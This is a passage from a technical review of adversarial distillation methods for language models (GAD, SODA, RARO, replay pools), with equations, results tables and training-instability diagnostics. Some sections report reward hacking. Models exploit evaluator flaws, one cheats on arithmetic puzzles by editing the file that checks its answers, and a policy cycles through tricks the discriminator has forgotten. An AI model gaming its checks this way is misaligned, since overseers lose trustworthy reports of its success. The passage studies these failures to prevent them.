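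Retraining cannot remove an error the discriminator cannot detect. GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the student, so it probably lacks many of the same facts. If the student invents a plausible date, the discriminator may be unable to tell it from the teacher's correct one, however often it is retrained. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns of a related problem, in which a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other until they settle into a less visible form of reward hacking.

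### SODA replaces the discriminator with old answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, questioned whether distillation needs a co-trained discriminator at all. SODA, short for "semi on-policy distillation with alignment", collects one answer to each prompt from the original student before any training. It then fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers. Finally, it trains the student for one epoch to prefer the teacher's answer to its own old one, using direct preference optimization (DPO). With $q_\theta$ for the student and $q_w$ for a frozen copy made after fine-tuning, the loss for a pair is

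$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{q_\theta(y_{\text{teacher}})}{q_w(y_{\text{teacher}})}-\beta\log\frac{q_\theta(y_{\text{old}})}{q_w(y_{\text{old}})}\right)$$

This is GAD's Bradley-Terry loss with the discriminator's score $D(x,y)$ replaced by $\beta\log(q_\theta/q_w)$, which uses the student's own probabilities. SODA therefore needs no second network, no reward and no new answers during training.

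It can still overshoot, however. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the student unchanged at 50:50 in the two-answer example. The loss is then lowest when $\beta$ times the log-odds of a direct answer equals $\log 4$. Chen and colleagues use $\beta=0.1$, which gives odds of $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, compared with the teacher's four to one. A single epoch presumably stops well short of that. Chen and colleagues argue that the old answers lose influence as the student moves away from them, which limits over-optimisation. The corrections do shrink as the student's preference grows, but in this example they are still not zero when the student matches the teacher's mixture.

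The next table gives the average GPT-4o score over the four test sets.

| Student | Fine-tuning | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.5 | 48.2 | **48.3** |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.6 | 50.2 | **50.8** |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.5 | 48.7 | **49.8** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 49.7 | **51.3** |

SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons, with an average lead of 0.9 points. For the 7B student, SODA took about 4 hours on eight H100 processors and used 36.6 gigabytes of memory per processor, while GAD took 40 hours and used 50.4 gigabytes.

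The saving in time is more convincing than the 0.9-point lead in quality. Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper and evaluated their own students slightly differently. Their students always chose the most likely next token, whereas Ye and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge each pair of answers in both orders. Differences like these could account for some or all of the lead.

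Chen and colleagues got better results when they used the student's old answers as the rejected ones than with the alternatives they tried. On LMSYS, the 3B Qwen student scored 49.2 with its own old answers, 48.0 with answers from a Llama model and 47.7 with deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini. Replacing the old answers with new ones from the partly trained student lowered the score to 48.5 after 100 steps, or 47.8 after 200. They explain that the newer answers are closer to the teacher's, so the contrast is weaker. They expect the method to fail when the student is nearly as strong as its teacher, because the student's original answers may not deserve rejection.

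This preference for old answers seems compatible with the failure of Ye and colleagues' frozen discriminator, which also learned from an earlier version of the student. That student kept writing new answers and received rewards for whatever the discriminator overrated. SODA trains only on stored answers, so it never rewards a new one and the student cannot search for errors in a score. Chen and colleagues did not report the length of SODA's answers, which would show whether it also avoids GAD's milder drift.

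## Why does training become unstable, and what steadies it?

Retraining the discriminator limits reward hacking, but it means each network learns from another that keeps changing. This can go wrong in four ways. The discriminator may be too strong to give a useful signal, the reward may change faster than the agent can adapt, the discriminator may stop detecting tricks the agent used earlier, or its scores may become mostly noise once the agent's output is nearly as good as the data. Researchers can often tell which problem they have from the training curves.

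### Reading the training curves

When the discriminator is too strong, its accuracy is near 100 per cent and its loss is near zero, while the agent's reward stays flat and low because every sample gets almost the same bad score. This happened when SeqGAN started from a poorly trained generator. Remedies include GAD's warm-up and skipping some of the discriminator's updates. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) updated the discriminator only while its accuracy was below 80 per cent, and multiplied its score by the result of a correctness test.

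A discriminator can be large without being too strong. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a separate discriminator's probability $D$ as the reward. On multiplication of four-digit numbers, the trained model reached 86.1 per cent accuracy with a discriminator of 0.6 billion parameters and 94.9 per cent with one of 4 billion. When the reward came from a program that checked the product, accuracy was 93.8 per cent, though over fewer training steps. GAD had not benefited from a larger discriminator. The difference may arise because Bou and colleagues skip updates to the discriminator when its recent accuracy is too high, which keeps a large one from getting far ahead of the language model.

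When the reward changes after every update, the reward curve looks like a sawtooth. The agent finds a feature that raises its score, the discriminator learns to recognise that feature, and the score drops. This pattern often means that retraining is working. In one of Damani and colleagues' tasks, a model could cheat on arithmetic puzzles by editing the file that tested its answers. Cheating increased around step 30 and then fell to almost nothing, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

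Freezing the discriminator would remove the sawtooth, but also this correction. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write biomedical abstracts that a frozen language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, would mistake for real ones. The reward rose steadily, and by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters.

A compromise is to compute rewards with a second copy of the discriminator that changes more slowly. If $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the discriminator in training and $\bar\phi$ for those of the copy, each update sets

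$$\bar\phi \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar\phi+\alpha\,\phi$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the copy takes about seven updates to absorb half of a sudden change. Bou and colleagues used such a copy in their hardest experiment, writing abstracts for grant proposals. The model's performance still dropped and recovered several times.

Forgetting produces similar swings, because the agent can return to an old trick that the discriminator no longer recognises and earn a high reward again. Testing the discriminator on stored samples from earlier in training distinguishes forgetting from an ordinary sawtooth. In the grant experiment, the discriminator's accuracy repeatedly fell and recovered on new abstracts but stayed high on old ones. Forgetting was therefore not the main problem in that run, which included old samples in the discriminator's training data.

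Once the generator and discriminator are nearly matched, the discriminator's accuracy approaches 50 per cent. How much this matters depends on the form of the reward. Suppose the discriminator gives one answer a 55 per cent chance of coming from the expert and a worse answer 45 per cent. If the reward is the probability itself, the better answer always earns more. If the reward is a yes-or-no verdict drawn with that probability, the two answers earn the same about half the time, and when they differ, the worse answer earns more 40 per cent of the time. In the multiplication task, where the reward was the probability, the discriminator still gave higher scores to answers with smaller errors even as its accuracy approached 50 per cent.

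Training curves can be steady even when the agent is not learning its task. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes a GAIL agent for a table game in which a peg strikes a ball. The discriminator's accuracy settled between 55 and 60 per cent, and its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 that guessing would give, yet the agent played badly. The discriminator received only one moment of play at a time and had learned to associate expert play with staying close to the ball.

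### RARO, one model in two roles

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025; published at ICML 2026) gives the most detailed record of these failures in a language model. Its method, RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization), trains a model to reason using only questions and experts' answers, without a verifier, a program that checks whether a new answer is correct.

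Maximum likelihood is awkward here because the data contain no reasoning. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is a sum over every chain of reasoning $z$ that could lead to it,

$$\pi(a\mid q)=\sum_z \pi(a,z\mid q)$$

and there are far too many chains to add up. Cai and colleagues instead learn a reward that rises for experts' answers and falls for the model's own. They prove that this follows the gradient of the likelihood, provided that the policy is always the best one for the current reward and KL penalty. A real policy only approximates this, and the proof is for a discriminator that judges one answer at a time, whereas RARO's compares two.

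Each round of training has three steps:

1. The model reads a question, reasons, and gives an answer.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, compares this answer with the expert's. It reasons again, then either picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.
3. GRPO updates the model on both roles at once.

Write $\mathbf 1[\,\cdot\,]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The rewards are

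$$R_{\text{discriminator}}=\mathbf 1[\text{picks the expert's answer}]+t_D\,\mathbf 1[\text{tie}]$$

$$R_{\text{answerer}}=\mathbf 1[\text{picks the model's answer}]+t_A\,\mathbf 1[\text{tie}]$$

On mathematical tasks, Cai and colleagues set the reward for a tie to $t_D=0.55$ for the discriminator and $t_A=0.6$ for the answer. If the discriminator's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing gives it an average reward of $p$, so declaring a tie is better whenever $p$ is below 0.55. Ties reduce noise. Without them, sixteen equally good answers would get rewards of 0 or 1 at random, and GRPO would reinforce the ones that happened to get 1. If all sixteen comparisons end in ties, every answer gets 0.6 and GRPO leaves the policy unchanged.

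The discriminator takes half of its training comparisons from the current batch and half from a replay buffer, which stores every answer the model has given during training. Using one model for both roles saves memory and keeps the extra time per step moderate. A RARO step took 310 seconds on one task and 330 on another, compared with 270 and 250 for training with a verifier. RARO also needed more steps, because the discriminator first had to learn to judge answers.

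### RARO's results against a verifier

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. DeepMath is a large collection of mathematics problems. For poetry, GPT-5 compared the model's poem with a published one written to the same brief. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Countdown and DeepMath, and the percentage of comparisons the model won for poetry. The "best alternative" is the strongest of four methods that used the same expert answers without a verifier.

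| Task | Model size | Before training | Best alternative | RARO | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | **54.4** | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 29.6 | 37.7 | **41.3** | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3B | 39.4 | 43.1 | **49.1** | 55.8 |
| DeepMath | 7B | 44.2 | 49.3 | **57.5** | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 1.5B | 0.0 | 2.3 | **7.8** | none exists |
| Poetry | 3B | 0.0 | 6.6 | **17.2** | none exists |
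| Poetry | 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | **25.0** | none exists |

RARO achieved 94 per cent of the verifier's improvement on Countdown, but only 55 to 60 per cent on DeepMath. The difference makes sense because checking a Countdown expression takes only a little arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer may require solving the problem.

The discriminator learned something about correctness. When the 7B model generated sixteen answers to each DeepMath problem and the discriminator chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent.

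The poetry result is harder to interpret. In *SoftmaxGRPO*, Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B model with a modified version of GRPO and a simple reward for textual similarity to the reference. They report a poetry score of 68.0 out of 100, against 67.8 for RARO. They cite Qwen3 for their judge, while RARO's score came from GPT-5, so the two figures may not be comparable. It is still unclear whether poetry needs an adversarial reward. RARO scored higher than the similarity reward on DeepMath (41.3 against 39.7) and, by a wider margin, on Countdown (54.4 against 48.4).

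### Cycling, constant ties and oscillation

Cai and colleagues then removed one part of RARO at a time and retrained the 1.5B model on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | **41.3** |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4 |
| No ties | 38.6 |
| Discriminator judges one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Discriminator gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9 |
| No replay of old answers | 35.4 |

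Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, because the test has only 635 problems. The loss from removing replay, 5.9 points, is a little over twice the standard error of the difference. The loss from removing ties, 2.7 points, is about equal to that standard error, so chance could easily explain the loss. The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs. The training curves are therefore at least as informative as the final accuracies.

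Without replay, the discriminator's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues explain that the policy was cycling through a fixed set of tricks, reusing each one after the discriminator had forgotten it. Eventually the discriminator output a tie every time. Its reward encourages this, because a discriminator that is right less than 55 per cent of the time gets more reward from ties.

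Constant ties are also hard to escape because every answer gets a reward of 0.6 and every verdict gets 0.55, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from in either role. The same collapse occurred when the discriminator had to give its verdict without reasoning first.

Ties reduce noise, and a high rate of them is not by itself a sign of collapse. In the full version of RARO, the discriminator declared ties in about 70 per cent of comparisons after 150 steps, and the policy kept improving. But the finished model solved only 41 per cent of the test problems. If its accuracy in training was similar, many of the ties must have been on wrong answers, each of which received a reward of 0.6.

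The policy's reward varied much more during training when the discriminator scored each answer alone than when it also saw an expert's answer. The expert's answer gives the discriminator a fixed point of comparison for each question, so it doesn't need a separate standard for how good an answer to a hard question should be.

Training on poetry remained unstable even with every component in place. The rewards of both roles and the score on validation prompts oscillated while the 7B model trained, although the overall trend was upward. Cai and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have relied on temporary quirks in the poems, or that the swings may reflect ambiguity in the task, since many styles of poem are equally good. They report the checkpoint with the best validation score, so the 25 per cent win rate does not reflect the drops in performance between peaks.

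Damani and colleagues traced a similar problem in story writing to a crude feature, story length. A discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on length, which swung widely in the model's stories during training. The swings became much smaller when another language model first summarised each story's plot, style and tone, and the discriminator read only the summaries. The model's stories also won more comparisons with human ones. The system also used replay, drawing half of the old samples from recent steps and half from the whole run. Damani and colleagues say they reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

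### Why the choice of old answers changes the reward

RARO's experiment shows that replay helps, but not how it changes the reward. Ma and colleagues studied that question in September 2026 with a modified version of GAD. Their method, persistent-negative distillation, keeps a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons between a teacher's answer and a student's, about 16 steps' worth. Half of each discriminator batch comes from this pool instead of from new comparisons, so the discriminator needs no extra computation. GRPO still trains the student only on new answers.

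The log-density ratio that the best discriminator learns depends on which student answers it trains on. With $\pi$ for the current student, $h$ for the answers in the pool and $\rho$ for the pool's share of the batch, those answers follow the mixture

$$q_\rho=(1-\rho)\,\pi+\rho\,h$$

and the score for an answer $y$ is $\log\big(p(y)/q_\rho(y)\big)$ plus a constant for the prompt. Changing the pool therefore changes the reward, even when the student and teacher stay the same.

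Take again the teacher that answers directly 80 per cent of the time and otherwise asks a clarifying question. This time the student does the opposite. Without replay, a direct answer outscores a question by

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\log\frac{0.2}{0.8}=\log 16=2.77$$

Now suppose the pool contains equal numbers of each and supplies half the batch. The mixture is then 35 per cent direct answers and 65 per cent questions, and the gap shrinks to

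$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.35}-\log\frac{0.2}{0.65}=\log 7.43=2.01$$

Ma and colleagues argue that replay makes the reward less sensitive to a brief shift in the student's behaviour. In this example, however, the smaller gap would not affect training, because GRPO divides rewards by their spread. With only two possible rewards, the advantages are the same whether the gap is 2.77 or 2.01. Replay matters when there are three or more kinds of answer, because it can then change their order.

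Suppose a student has just stopped making wrong guesses and begun refusing to answer instead. With invented percentages, the rewards are as follows.

| Answer | Teacher | Student now | Pool | Reward without replay | Reward with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0.47 | **0.47** |
| Wrong guess | 10% | 5% | 45% | **0.69** | −0.92 |
| Refusal | 10% | 45% | 5% | −1.50 | −0.92 |

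Without replay, wrong guesses get the highest reward, because the student now makes fewer of them than the teacher does. A large update could send the student back to guessing. With replay, correct answers get the highest reward. The discriminator is perfect in both cases, so this kind of cycling can happen even when the discriminator forgets nothing.

Replay also biases the reward. Suppose the student in the two-answer example has reached the teacher's mixture of 80 per cent direct answers, but the pool still contains equal numbers of each. The batch is then 65 per cent direct answers, and a direct answer still scores 0.77 higher than a question when the gap should be zero. The reward pushes the student past the teacher's mixture until the old answers leave the pool. A pool that covers only 16 steps limits this bias. A buffer of every past answer, like RARO's, guards against older tricks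 but takes longer to reflect the student's current behaviour.

Ma and colleagues prove that the discriminator's loss on a mixed batch is at least $\rho$ times its loss on the old comparisons, so it cannot achieve a low loss while failing badly on them. They also divide the reward's expected squared error into variance and squared bias. Replay reduces this error if it lowers the variance by more than the squared bias it adds. They assume that this condition holds and that a discriminator trained only on new answers is right on average, but they do not show that real training meets the condition.

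The experiments are better evidence. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with and without the replay pool, three times each, from the same warmed-up models. Averaged over four question sets, replay raised the score by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and on which of three language models judged the answers. Scores were higher with replay in all 24 combinations of student, judge and question set, but these combinations share many prompts, so they are not independent tests.

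Over 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance six times in the run without replay and once in the run with it. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 8.7 percentage points without replay and 6.8 with it. Ma and colleagues do not claim that this steadiness caused the better scores, and six dips in 748 updates are unlikely to have done much harm. Average accuracy was about 90 per cent in both runs, so the student was learning from a discriminator that was usually right. The balanced discriminator in *KlaskTron-IL* was far less useful to its agent.

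### From the discriminator's scores to GRPO's updates

GAD's discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above each of the student's. GRPO then uses those scores to compare the student's answers with one another. Cui and colleagues showed in September 2026 that a discriminator can get better at ranking the teacher's answer above the student's while becoming less useful for comparing the student's answers. They call this a mismatch in groupwise reward geometry, where "groupwise reward geometry" is how the scores for one prompt are spread out.

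Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers have an average score of 0. GAD's Bradley-Terry loss is 0.127 if both student answers score 0, but it averages 0.181 if they score 1 and −1. The loss rises increasingly steeply with a student answer's score, so for any fixed average score, the average loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same.

An ideal discriminator would learn the log-density ratio, which differs between answers, but this requires enough data to show how often the teacher would give each possible answer. In practice, the discriminator gets one teacher answer per prompt, and the student's answers are almost always worded differently. The data then contain little information about how the student's answers should rank against each other, while the loss pulls their scores together.

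Groups with nearly equal scores are a problem because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. Two answers with scores of 1.00 and 1.01 get advantages of −1 and +1, and so do two answers with scores of 1 and 3. Both pairs therefore have the same influence on the student, even though an error of 0.02 could reverse the ranking of the first pair but not the second.

In a GAD run of 1,500 steps, about 8.5 per cent of groups were flat, with less than 15 per cent of the typical spread, and this share barely changed throughout. In a test with a 1B Llama student, sampling twice as many answers per prompt lowered the share of flat groups only from 8.0 to 6.8 per cent.

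Cui and colleagues correct the scores in two stages. The first adds a term to the discriminator's loss. If $r_{(1)}\le\dots\le r_{(N)}$ are the sorted scores of the student's $N$ answers, $\mu$ is their average and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, the term is

$$L_{\text{spread}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(r_{(j)}-\mu-\Phi^{-1}\big(\tfrac{j-0.5}{N}\big)\Big)^2$$

It pulls the scores towards the spacing of a normal distribution. For eight answers, the targets are 0.16, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.53 above the average, and the same distances below it.

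The second stage changes the rewards just before GRPO uses them. It standardises the scores in each group and raises their absolute values to the power 1.5, keeping the signs. A standardised score of 0.25 becomes 0.125, while a score of 2 becomes 2.83. This preserves the order of the scores but gives more weight to clear differences and less to small ones. GRPO then computes its advantages in the usual way.

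With GPT-5 as the teacher and four small students, the two stages together beat GAD in all 16 comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.6 points, and added about 0.1 per cent to the training time. The stages depend on each other, at least early on. After one adversarial epoch, the spread term alone lowered the 3B Qwen student's score from 48.4 to 47.5, and the power alone raised it to 48.9, but both together raised it to 50.2. After a second epoch, the spread term alone reached 49.6, against 48.5 for GAD.

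The spread term's weakness is that it requires the same spread whether or not the answers differ in quality. It also keeps the discriminator's existing order, so it can widen the gaps in a mistaken ranking as easily as in a correct one. This risk is greatest when the student nearly matches the teacher and most remaining differences are errors. Cui and colleagues show that the new advantages resist noise better. After they added 10 per cent noise, the top answer stayed on top in 91 per cent of groups, compared with 80 per cent under GAD. A noise-resistant ranking can still be wrong, so the better evaluation scores are the main evidence that the rankings were useful.

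Cai et al. and Damani et al. use a simpler approach to the same problem. They subtract the group's average reward but do not divide by the spread, so a group with nearly equal rewards produces only a small update. This limits the damage from noise without introducing artificial differences, but the student learns little from those prompts.

### Causes, remedies and evidence

| Cause | Sign in the curves | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
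|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator too strong | Accuracy near 100%, agent's reward flat and low | Warm-up for the generator | Moderate: GAD's scores fell without it |
| | | Skipped discriminator updates | Weak: usually one of several measures in the same system |
| Reward changes after every update | Reward rises and falls in a sawtooth | Slowly updated copy of the discriminator | Weak: used alongside replay, and large swings remained |
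| | | Replay of recent answers | Fairly strong: matched runs with two students, gains of 1 to 2 points |
| Discriminator forgets old tricks | Repeated swings, with falling accuracy on stored samples | Replay from the whole run | Moderate: removing it from RARO caused cycling and collapse, but on one task and one model size |
| Noisy scores when nearly matched | Accuracy near 50%, rewards vary widely between similar answers | Comparison with an expert's answer | Moderate: much steadier rewards in RARO, with a less certain gain in accuracy |
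| | | Ties | Weak: the gain in accuracy is within the margin of error |
| | | Wider spread of scores within each group | Moderate: consistent gains across students, but from one team |
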